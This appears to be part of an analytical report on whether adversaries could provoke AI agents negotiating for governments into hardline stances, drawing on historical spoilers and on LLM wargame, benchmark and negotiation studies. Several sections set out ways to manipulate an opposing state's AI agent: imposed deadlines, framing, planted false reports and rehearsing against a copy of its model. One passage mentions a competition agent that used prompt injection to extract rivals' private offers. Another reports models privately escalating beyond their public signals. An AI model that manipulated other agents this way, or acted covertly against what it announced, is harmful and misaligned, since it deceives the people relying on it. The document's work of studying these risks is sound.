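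Modern historians disagree about Bismarck's intentions as well. Becker (2008), in *The Franco-Prussian Conflict of 1870*, attributes to Bismarck a concept of "provoked defensive war", in which a state manoeuvres its opponent into attacking. He notes that Bismarck also leaked a report from the Prussian ambassador in Paris, and calls this a sort of second Ems Dispatch. Wetzel (2008), in *A Reply to Josef Becker's Response*, points out that Bismarck did not pursue the Spanish candidacy consistently. Bismarck said he was satisfied when Leopold turned down the throne in 1869, and he had good reason to think that Napoleon III would never fight, since the emperor had backed away from war in 1866. A reviewer in The Spectator (1958) concluded that Bismarck had used the candidacy to provoke France, but half-heartedly, and would probably have acted differently if he had expected a war.

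Bismarck's confession is inconclusive because he had every reason to exaggerate his cunning once the war had been won. Wetzel recalls the historian A. J. P. Taylor's remark that one of Bismarck's later statements is evidence of what he thought in 1892, not in 1870. Becker reports that nobody has found the original telegram in the Prussian archives. Bismarck wanted France to harden and gained when it did, but the evidence that he caused it is weaker, because the French government had already turned a diplomatic victory into a new demand.

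### Spoilers

Political scientists who study civil wars call people who wreck peace efforts "spoilers", a term from a 1997 article by Stephen Stedman. In the fuller version, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000) defines them as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. When they succeed, the results can be worse than the war the talks were meant to end. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi rejected the 1992 election result and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died.

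Stedman separates spoilers who have signed an agreement from those outside it. Insiders tend to work by stealth, complying just enough to look sincere, because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. Outsiders more often use open violence, such as murdering moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks. Manipulating an AI agent would give outsiders a stealthy method too.

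He also classifies spoilers by what they want. A "limited" spoiler has a specific demand, which the other parties may be able to meet. A "greedy" one expands or shrinks its aims according to the likely losses and risks. A "total" spoiler will not settle for less than all the power. In the payoff calculation, a higher chance of exposure should deter a greedy spoiler but do much less to deter a total one, which would gladly accept c to stop a compromise.

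Stedman's definition is too narrow to cover an adversary that pushes a negotiating AI into a hardline stance, because it requires violence and applies only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a peace agreement. Such an adversary would probably act earlier and without violence. So it makes sense to count as a spoiler any party, inside or outside the talks, that gains if they fail and acts to bring that about. Newman and Richmond, who edited a United Nations University volume on the subject, likewise count governments and diasporas as potential spoilers. They also warn that a badly designed or imposed peace process can itself produce spoiling. A party that rejects a bad deal may simply be protecting its own people's interests.

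### Making moderates look untrustworthy

In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) explain how a small group of extremists can stop two larger sides from making peace. In their model, a government is negotiating with moderates on the other side but does not know whether they will keep their word. Extremists from the moderates' side then attack, and the government has to decide whether the moderates could not stop the attack or chose not to. The attack looks like bad faith if the government had thought the moderates were strong enough to stop it, but reveals little about their intentions if it had thought they were too weak.

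Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the government is 70 per cent confident that the moderates are sincere, and thinks insincere moderates would let an attack through 90 per cent of the time. If it believes the moderates are strong, it expects sincere ones to let an attack through only 20 per cent of the time, so an attack cuts its confidence to 34 per cent (0.14/0.41). If it believes they are weak, it expects even sincere ones to let an attack through 80 per cent of the time, so its confidence falls only to 67 per cent (0.56/0.83). An attack therefore does far more damage to the talks when the government overestimates how much control the moderates have.

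Kydd and Walter test this on the attacks that Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, carried out during the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Hamas set off four bombs in the weeks after the first accord of September 1993, and another series in April 1994, before the next agreement. Neither series stopped the process. In 1994 only 35 per cent of Israelis thought the PLO would be able to control the violence even after it took over Gaza and Jericho. In January 1996 the PLO leader, Yasser Arafat, won the first Palestinian election with 88 per cent of the vote and suddenly looked strong. Hamas began a new bombing campaign in February, Israeli support for the process fell sharply, and in May the Labor government lost an election to the more hardline Likud party.

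The pattern fits the model well, but it consists of a few episodes in one conflict. The 1996 bombings may instead have been revenge for Israel's recent assassination of a Hamas bomb-maker known as "the engineer". Kydd and Walter counter this explanation with another team's data, which show that Palestinian groups did not generally respond in kind to Israeli actions. But those data cover 1991 to 1995, so they cannot show why Hamas attacked in 1996. Some scholars also think the Oslo process was flawed from the start, in which case the bombs may only have hastened its failure.

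A later episode suggests what can protect talks from sabotage. Hamas carried out ten attacks between July and October 1998, yet Israel's Likud prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, still signed the Wye agreement that October. Kydd and Walter attribute this partly to the agreement's terms. Israel would withdraw only after the Palestinians had met their security obligations, and the CIA would check whether they had, so Israelis no longer had to judge Arafat's sincerity from the latest bombing. Public opinion had also swung back towards the talks by then, so the terms don't fully explain why Netanyahu signed.

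### From people to machines

These saboteurs all hardened the principal rather than tampering with the negotiator. Benedetti delivered the demand that Paris had given him, while Bismarck provoked the ministers and newspapers behind him. Hamas swayed voters. An AI agent negotiating for either principal would have been following its mandate if it then took a harder line. An adversary that can get what it wants by editing a press release has little reason to attempt the technically difficult task of manipulating an AI. The precedents support the second premise of the hardline argument, but they offer no evidence for the third or fourth, that an adversary can influence an AI and that the influence can harden it.

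A government can also disown a machine's decision more easily than its own. After 19 July, France could not say that its declaration of war had been a mistake. But if A's agent wrecks the talks by refusing 60, A's ministers can announce that it malfunctioned and accept 60 the next morning. B would then gain little from the refusal, unless A's allies suspected that the malfunction was an excuse or events had moved too fast for the offer to remain open.

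Kydd and Walter's mechanism applies more directly to AI agents. An agent told to judge whether B can be trusted faces the same problem as Israeli voters did in 1996. A third state could publish a false report that B's militias had broken a ceasefire and leave the agent to infer bad faith. This would require far fewer resources than a bombing campaign. If language models draw the inference as people do, the false report should work best against an agent that assumes B's government controls every armed group on its side. A could copy the Wye arrangement by telling its agent to count a violation only after independent monitors confirm it.

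## How readily AI models take hard positions without being attacked

If A's agent rejects an offer of 60 and the talks collapse, A's government needs to know how often the agent would have rejected it anyway before blaming an outsider. If the agent rejects that offer nine times in ten without interference, an adversary can do little to make it more hardline. If it normally rejects the offer once in ten, but nine times in ten when it has to decide by Friday, an adversary who can set the deadline hardly needs to tamper with the agent.

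Researchers have measured something close to this baseline by putting language models in charge of states in a simulated crisis. They mostly count escalation, which covers steps that raise the intensity or stakes of a conflict, such as threats, blockades and attacks. But an agent can escalate without taking a hardline stance, for example by recommending that A move troops to the border and then accepting 60. Evidence that models favour force is therefore only indirect evidence about whether they would refuse a good deal.

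### Differences between models

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reran part of it for *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a single model played all eight nations in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, it chose each day from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first. Even when the game began without a conflict, Rivera and colleagues saw little de-escalation from any model except GPT-4, whereas people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious.

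The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one that had not gone through the later stage of training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison suggests that much of a model's restraint comes from that stage.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be easier for developers to repeat than a long simulation. It tests seven models on 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, state A has declared a border treaty void and state B considers the matter settled. The model must advise A either to accept B's position or to send troops into the disputed area and negotiate from there. Swapping different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. None has a correct answer, so the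 results show only how models compare with one another.

The models differed most on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most restrained. Recommendations also varied by country. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the models advised the United States and Britain to use it more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

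The models' answers also depended on which options they were given. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked aggressive when it had to choose between using force and not using it, but it usually chose to threaten force when that was an option. On intervention, every model chose the strongest response less often when a milder one was available.

The scenarios on cooperation come closest to negotiation, because they concern whether a state should join, break or enforce an agreement. Every model recommended the cooperative option to each of the five main countries more than 75 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models of 2024 did not refuse agreements by default.

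The follow-up is less reassuring. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In a crisis, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose a strike less than 2 per cent of the time.

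On arms control, GLM turned down cooperation in 72 per cent of answers and Gemini in 69 per cent. ERNIE, the most cooperative model, accepted it in 59 per cent. A further check suggests that the format exaggerated the models' tendency to refuse deals, because they could only accept or decline and had no way to make a counter-offer. The researchers reran a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked models that picked it what they would do instead. In 14 of 24 arms-control answers, the model rejected both original options, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as negotiators constantly do.

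Every arms-control question also included the opinion of a local official. Nobody knows how the models would have answered without it.

### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues asked each question in the nuclear benchmark five times, shuffling the order of the options. On escalation, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched like this on 42 per cent of questions, which accounts for much of its high rate of nuclear answers. But Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, chose nuclear strikes most often.

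This inconsistency makes it harder to detect manipulation by rerunning an agent without the suspect material. Suppose the agent refuses 60 by chance in one run out of five. If investigators rerun it five times without the material, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will accept every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They could then easily conclude, wrongly, that the material had caused the original refusal. They would need dozens of runs with the material and dozens without it, and even then they could only estimate how much it had raised the risk of refusal.

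In the nuclear benchmark, the models' advice also varied with the state they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sound advice, since the states have different nuclear doctrines. But in the 2025 test, which covered conventional force and older models, the United States was among the countries that received the most aggressive advice. A government therefore cannot assume that a model will give it moderate advice just because the model did so for another country.

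### Payne's nuclear crisis games

A single multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves when an opponent keeps pushing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

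In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne had given each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A score of 450 marked the first nuclear strike on a military target.

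GPT-5.2 and Claude acted roughly as they had signalled in about three-quarters of their turns, and Gemini in half. Claude's consistency depended on the stakes. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. A government that monitored only its agent's public messages could miss such escalation.

#### Deadlines

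Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It also escalated further when there was a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games, the score for moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline, which falls between the scores for threatening the enemy's cities and for giving a final warning before a launch.

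In one game, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind at turn 15. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won.

The split in GPT-5.2's results is unlikely to be due to chance. It won six of these 12 games and lost six, including all four open-ended games. If deadlines had made no difference, six losses would have included all four of those games only about 3 per cent of the time. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the model learned that its opponent was preparing a nuclear first strike, and in another that the opponent meant to overthrow its government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same story with and without a deadline would isolate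 the deadline's effect.

Deadlines do not make every model take a harder line. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline, and its typical level of escalation barely changed.

#### No concessions

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to proposing a ceasefire to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, and this made up about 7 per cent of moves.

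That result most resembles a hardline stance in this body of research, but the game's rules gave the models little reason to concede. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a five-point lead won the game. No division of the territory would have left both sides better off than fighting, so there was no zone of agreement. Some scenarios also discouraged concessions by warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down.

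The game therefore cannot show that a model would turn down an offer worth 60 when war is worth 50. Still, a model could have made a symbolic gesture while giving up very little territory, and none tried this to see whether the opponent would respond. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side offered a concession, even though both stayed at or below the lowest level of nuclear signalling for all 40 turns.

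#### Threats

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of these threats and held steady or escalated after 73 per cent. Threats therefore seldom worked, but the 73 per cent combines holding steady with escalating, so it does not show how often threats made matters worse. Payne also gives no comparable rate for turns without a threat. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and failed to back up many of them, so these percentages mostly reflect how opponents treated one model with a reputation for bluffing.

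#### What the 95 per cent figure means

The study's most widely quoted number, 95 per cent, has caused confusion about whether it refers to nuclear signalling or nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline, but in the same press release Payne says that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne saying that such weapons appeared in almost all games.

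The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games. The fighting also reached a score of 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in 95 per cent of games. Each figure corresponds to 20 games out of 21, and both are consistent with the paper's separate results for each model.

The second figure probably overstates how often models decided to use nuclear weapons. It counts every action scored at 450 or above, including two, at 850 and 950, that only threaten a strategic strike. The simulation also had random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and at least one occurred in 86 per cent of games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less escalatory action that an accident replaced. A model may therefore have deliberately fired a nuclear weapon in fewer than 95 per cent of games, though the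 share was clearly high.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which escalation often stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining.

### The game or the model?

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see similar escalation in their own wargame. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new battlefield nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective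 of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals assigned in a game rather than anything built into the models. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in two ways. Its players had no assigned goals, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. That would show which of the two matters, at least for that model.

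The third version resembles a real negotiating mandate more than it may seem. A minister might tell an ambassador to "settle this dispute on our terms," and the ambassador would understand that some compromise was still acceptable. An AI agent might take the instruction literally and refuse to compromise. If Red's government would have accepted less, that refusal would be a hardline stance, even though nobody outside the government had changed the agent's instructions.

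Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study wargames, put more of the blame on the models' training data. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats, commitment and resolve, and contains much less about ending a war or tolerating defeat. They name Schelling as one of the writers. They add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would pick up the exaggeration and miss the doubts. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation two years earlier and said that it still needed testing.

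A set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran provides some evidence for this view. France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, whatever had happened earlier. The models seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. But training text cannot fully explain why models take hard positions, since GPT-5.2 behaved differently in Payne's open-ended games than in those with deadlines, despite having the same training. The two explanations are compatible. A model may learn from its training text how a tough leader acts, and then act that way when its instructions or circumstances seem to call for it.

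An experiment with different languages supports the same conclusion. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional state, Alpha, in the last round of a board game about a scarce resource. Alpha could win at once with a nuclear strike, and its opponent could not retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

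Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of the English runs when Alpha was losing badly, and never when the sides were level or Alpha was ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs even when Alpha was far ahead. In Japanese, that rate fell to zero.

To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English, added an instruction to do all reasoning in a particular language, and ran each version 30 times. With Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The goal and the rules stayed the same, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. The model was already reasoning in English without the instruction, yet adding it raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. A government testing its own agent would probably not think to check whether such an instruction makes it more aggressive.

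In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language and situation. Launching was always the surest way to win, so a model that launched was doing what its leaders had asked. In the CSIS benchmark, the same model chose a nuclear strike in less than 2 per cent of its answers. In Payne's games it reached the tactical threshold 64 per cent of the time, although a whole game offers many chances to cross it. These gaps are far larger than most differences between models within a single study, which suggests that calling GPT-5.2 "hawkish" means little without specifying the goal, the rules and the alternatives.

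### Making a model more cautious

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should be able to restrain it. Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tested this in the version of Rivera's wargame that begins without a conflict. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, which had less safety training than most, and ran each variation ten times.

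First they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With the temperature at 1, the average escalation score was 6.37. At 0.5 it was 38 per cent lower, and at 0.01 it was 48 per cent lower. They then went back to a temperature of 1 and changed the prompt, adding fewer than 50 words to the original 1,800 or so:

| Addition to the prompt | Average escalation score | Change |
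|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| A short summary of research on escalation | – | −8% |
| An instruction to think about balancing goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Telling the model about escalation reduced it much less than making the model write down how to avoid it. With the strongest instruction, the nations took no nuclear actions, but they still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

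One small model and ten runs per variation are weak evidence for that conclusion. The study also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so an agent that gave away everything it was asked for would have earned an excellent score. A negotiator would want an instruction that stops the agent from refusing 60 without also making it accept 45, and this experiment cannot identify one.

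If a few dozen words can cut a model's escalation by more than half, a few dozen others might raise it by as much, though Elbaum and Panter did not test this. Touchent's instruction to reason in English shows that wording can raise escalation by accident.

### What an adversary could change

Outsiders have less access to the settings that seem to harden models most. An agent's objective is set in its mandate and system prompt, which ordinary messages can't change, although A's own ministers can write "on our terms" whenever they like. Whoever runs the agent also controls its temperature and the language it reasons in. B could write its messages in a different language, but when Touchent changed only the language of the prompt and kept the reasoning in English, the launch rate fell from 93 to 80 per cent, which could be due to chance.

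A deadline is much easier for B to impose. B can announce that its offer of 60 expires on Friday, and A's agent will read this as part of the talks. The deadline may or may not harden the agent's position. In Payne's games, a model that was losing when time ran out could avoid defeat only by escalating. In a negotiation, the agent could also accept the offer, so the same deadline might produce a deal. The risk of hardening would be greatest if A's agent treated no deal as a tolerable result but a concession as a defeat.

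B can also influence how the situation looks to the other side's AI. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding sentences to their crisis scenarios that said the state's survival was at risk and a strategic nuclear strike was an option. The share of nuclear answers rose modestly, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The scenarios presented these claims as established facts. A model might give them less weight in a message from its opponent, so an adversary would do better to get them into a source that the agent trusts.

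*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over sovereignty in Greenland, found a similar effect in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eight models it tested escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion. The statistical evidence is overwhelming, but the effect could still be small, because the study recorded more than 100,000 actions, enough to detect even a slight shift. The result does show that framing still affected the newer models.

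A largely controls its agent's options, such as whether it can make counter-offers, ask for more time or refer a question to a minister. B can narrow those options by insisting that A take an offer or leave it. In the CSIS arms-control questions, many models favoured conditional cooperation, which the questions did not allow. Given an ultimatum, an agent with the same preference might refuse a deal that it would have accepted after one more round of talks. A can guard against this by instructing its agent to answer every ultimatum with a counter-offer.

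All of these models are at least one generation behind the best available at the end of 2026, and a result from one version may not hold for the next. If A's agent runs on a public model, B can test it without waiting for new research, by setting up its own copy and rehearsing the talks against it. League and Dawson point out that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, and that knowing which models a rival uses could help to predict its decisions. B could note which deadlines and phrases most often led the copy to refuse 60. However, B would have to guess at A's system prompt, and because the real talks happen only once, a tactic that worked in 70 per cent of rehearsals could still fail.

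## Provoking an AI negotiator through ordinary messages

If B wants A's agent to turn down 60, B's simplest option is to send messages that make the agent less willing to agree. B can do this through the channel the two sides already use to negotiate, without access to A's computers.

Suppose B writes that A's president is a coward and that 60 is more than A deserves. This is provocation, because B sends the message openly and a human ambassador might react to it the same way the agent does.

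Deception depends on A not knowing something. If B hardens the agent with a forged order for an attack, the effect should disappear once A learns of the forgery, whereas an insult contains no falsehood to expose. Prompt injection depends on a weakness of the model, which follows text that a human reader would recognise as a trick. One message can combine these methods. For example, a deadline that B does not intend to enforce is both a provocation and a lie.

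### How words could change an agent's answer

When B's message arrives, A's software adds it to the text the model works from, which already contains the system prompt and the earlier exchange. The model reads the insult and the offer of 60 together and writes a reply that fits the whole text, so the reply depends partly on what kind of exchange this appears to be. In much of what models learn from, people haggling over a price answer an offer with a counter-offer, while people in a public quarrel refuse on principle. The insult could therefore make a refusal more likely. Later training pushes most models towards courtesy, which may cancel this effect or even lead the agent to concede.

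The agent's own replies also become part of the text it responds to. If it answered the first insult with a flat refusal, that refusal will be part of its input in the next round, and a second refusal will fit the conversation better than the first did. A slight change of tone could therefore grow over several rounds without the model feeling anything.

Researchers have tested only parts of this account. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play 19,200 two-player games of ten rounds each, in which both players chose between two actions every round. In half the games, the players first exchanged a non-binding one-sentence message, which economists call "cheap talk". The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them.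 With messages, they mostly settled on cooperating.

The researchers then replayed moments from these games with different text in place of the partner's message. One model, Qwen 2.5, became much steadier after reading the real message than after irrelevant text presented as the partner's words, so the content mattered. They also tried a standard sentence about mutual benefit and another about putting oneself first. The effect of the selfish sentence depended on whether the partner had just cooperated, and in two models it reversed. These models apparently interpreted the partner's words in light of its actions, as expected from the account above.

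None of this shows one agent pushing another into a harder stance. Lorè and colleagues measured how often a model changed its action, so a model that always refuses to cooperate counts as no less steady than one that always cooperates. The models they tested also had no offers to reject.

### The MIT negotiation competition

A much larger experiment did let agents turn down offers. In early 2025 Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had the agents negotiate with one another. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the entrants came from more than 40 countries and their agents held over 180,000 negotiations.

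All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The system prompt began with an instruction to forget any prior knowledge of negotiation and base all behaviour on the entrant's advice. It then gave the agent's role, the facts of the case and the advice. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the main round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles. The researchers scored the agents on the value they won for themselves, the value they created jointly, the impression they left on the other side and how few messages they needed.

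To compare styles, the researchers had another model rate each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning how forcefully the agent should press its own interests. An agent could score high on both. "Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get more out of the deal. "The Art of the Deal" scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, and its instructions recommended extreme demands, ultimatums and personal attacks.

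Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises. In the researchers' statistical model of the table negotiations, the deal rate is roughly 43 per cent for an agent with no warmth and 85 per cent for one with the maximum, if both are halfway up the scale for dominance. When warmer agents reached a deal, they got slightly worse terms in three of the four exercises. In the table negotiations, ten extra points of warmth cost an agent about $1.20 per completed deal but raised its average earnings by about $1.20 when failed talks were counted as zero.

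Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms but were more likely to reach an impasse. The detailed results suggest that coldness contributed to these impasses more than dominance did. Dominance had no clear relationship with the deal rate in any of the exercises, although dominant agents had longer conversations and longer conversations failed more often. An agent could apparently press its interests hard without driving the other side away, as long as it was pleasant.

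The entrant that came second in the competition for value claimed used prompt injection to get opposing agents to disclose offers they were supposed to keep private. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left. It tricked the other agents rather than provoking them, and they gave away too much, which is the opposite of taking a hardline stance.

### Did the other side harden, or just leave?

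In the chair exercise, the seller could sell the chair to a furniture store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120. Both would have gained from any price in between, yet 32 per cent of these negotiations ended without a deal. All of those were impasses by the definition used here, but it is hard to tell which side caused them.

According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from an agent called The Art of the Deal. They may have received no acceptable offer, in which case leaving is what their principals would want. They hardened only if they refused terms they would have accepted from a politer opponent.

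One of the researchers' published exchanges shows the difference. The Art of the Deal, as the seller, demanded $150 and ridiculed the buyer's offers. The buyer raised its bid from $100 to $125, which was more than the store would have charged. The seller refused and asked for $140. The buyer then went back to $120, the most it should have paid, and left when the seller would not lower its price. So it was the seller that took a hardline stance, refusing $125 for a chair that would otherwise bring it $40. The buyer never received a good offer, so the insults did not lead it to refuse one.

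That is only one negotiation, and insulted agents may well have taken a harder line in others. The published averages cannot show whether they did, because the entrants' instructions affected both an agent's tone and its terms. Entrants who told an agent to be cold often told it to demand a lot as well. The agent called "Loser", instructed only to be the worst negotiator possible, scored zero for warmth and zero for dominance. In its published exchange, it insulted nobody and held out for $200 until the buyer left. Failures like this make coldness look harmful in the statistics, even though nobody was provoked.

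The opposing agents were also following instructions. Some entrants had told their agents when to walk away, and all the agents were told to set aside what the model already knew about negotiating. The competition therefore provides little evidence about how an agent with an ordinary mandate would respond to abuse.

A proper test would send an agent the same series of offers in friendly and in hostile wording, and record the worst offer it accepted with each wording. It would also send both versions to human negotiators, roughly as in the experiment where a buyer messaged smartphone sellers. Vaccaro and Curhan's team has promised to release all its transcripts, so other researchers could at least check whether agents conceded more slowly after an insult.

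Between the competition's two rounds, entrants saw how their agents had done against the others. The 157 who took part in both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, for the second. A government might revise its agent's instructions in the same way after a disappointing round of talks, making the agent more hardline without an adversary having to provoke the agent itself.

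### Greedy parties and saboteurs

Diplomatic talks often have more than two parties, which gives an adversary more parties to influence. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six copies of GPT-4, now long outdated, negotiate over a development project such as an airport. The parties had to settle five issues, which allowed 720 possible deals. Each party had its own secret scores for the options and a minimum score it could accept. After 24 turns, the party leading the project proposed a final deal, which succeeded if at least five parties could accept it, including the leader and a party with a veto. About 55 of the 720 possible deals met that condition.

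In the basic version, the researchers told every agent to seek a balanced deal. In other versions, they told one or two agents to be greedy, meaning to get as much as possible while still preferring a deal to none. They also tried a saboteur, which gained most if the talks failed. They told it to isolate one of the other parties by promoting deals that this party would hate and the rest might like.

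| Version | Talks that ended in a valid deal |
|---|---|
| Everyone seeks a compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party, not the leader | 57% |
| Two greedy parties | 65% |
| Greedy leader | 27% |
| Saboteur that chooses its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

The saboteur is the closest thing in this research to Stedman's spoilers, but its effect is uncertain. The researchers ran each version 20 times, so the gap between 81 and 63 per cent amounts to three or four negotiations and could easily be due to chance. The saboteur's version was also harder to win, because all five other parties had to be satisfied.

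The saboteur also did not make the others more stubborn; they accommodated a difficult party or worked around it. Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that the compromising agents often repeated what the majority wanted and moved towards deals that the leader and the veto party were likely to accept. When one agent was greedy, the final deal sometimes gave it too much at the others' expense. The saboteur did better when it had a particular victim and its interests matched those of the leader and the veto party, because the three could form a coalition. The victim then ended up with a lower score.

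The greedy leader matters more for the hardline argument. It still preferred a deal to no deal, yet the success rate fell by two-thirds, a drop too large to be chance. The researchers suggest that outsiders could attack such talks by getting the leader to act greedily. Their experiment shows how much damage a greedy leader would do, but it doesn't show that messages could make a leader greedy, because the researchers wrote the greed into its instructions.

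### Judging an opponent by what it does

If insults can harden an agent's stance, one defence is to make its decisions depend less on what the other side writes. Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), in *TradeWar*, built an agent that works partly this way. In their simulation, six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of one another's trade over five years, and the software then calculates how much trade takes place and how it affects each economy.

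Their agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, chooses its aims and the limits of its concessions before it writes any messages. It also keeps a short profile of each opponent, covering trust, predictability and willingness to concede. Fixed rules update the profile according to what the opponent signs, how its demands change and whether it delivers. Friendly words do not improve the profile of an opponent that fails to deliver, and unfriendly words presumably would not worsen the profile of one that does. An insult from B would have to influence the agent's planning to affect the terms.

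An opponent could instead provoke such an agent through actions. In the simulation, falling short on a delivery counts against a country even when it lacked the capacity to deliver in full. A third state that disrupted B's exports might therefore turn A's agent against B, much as extremists' attacks can make moderates look insincere. Kong and colleagues did not test this. In one scenario they halved an energy exporter's capacity, but they reported the effect on the countries' economic scores, not whether the others became less willing to deal with the exporter.

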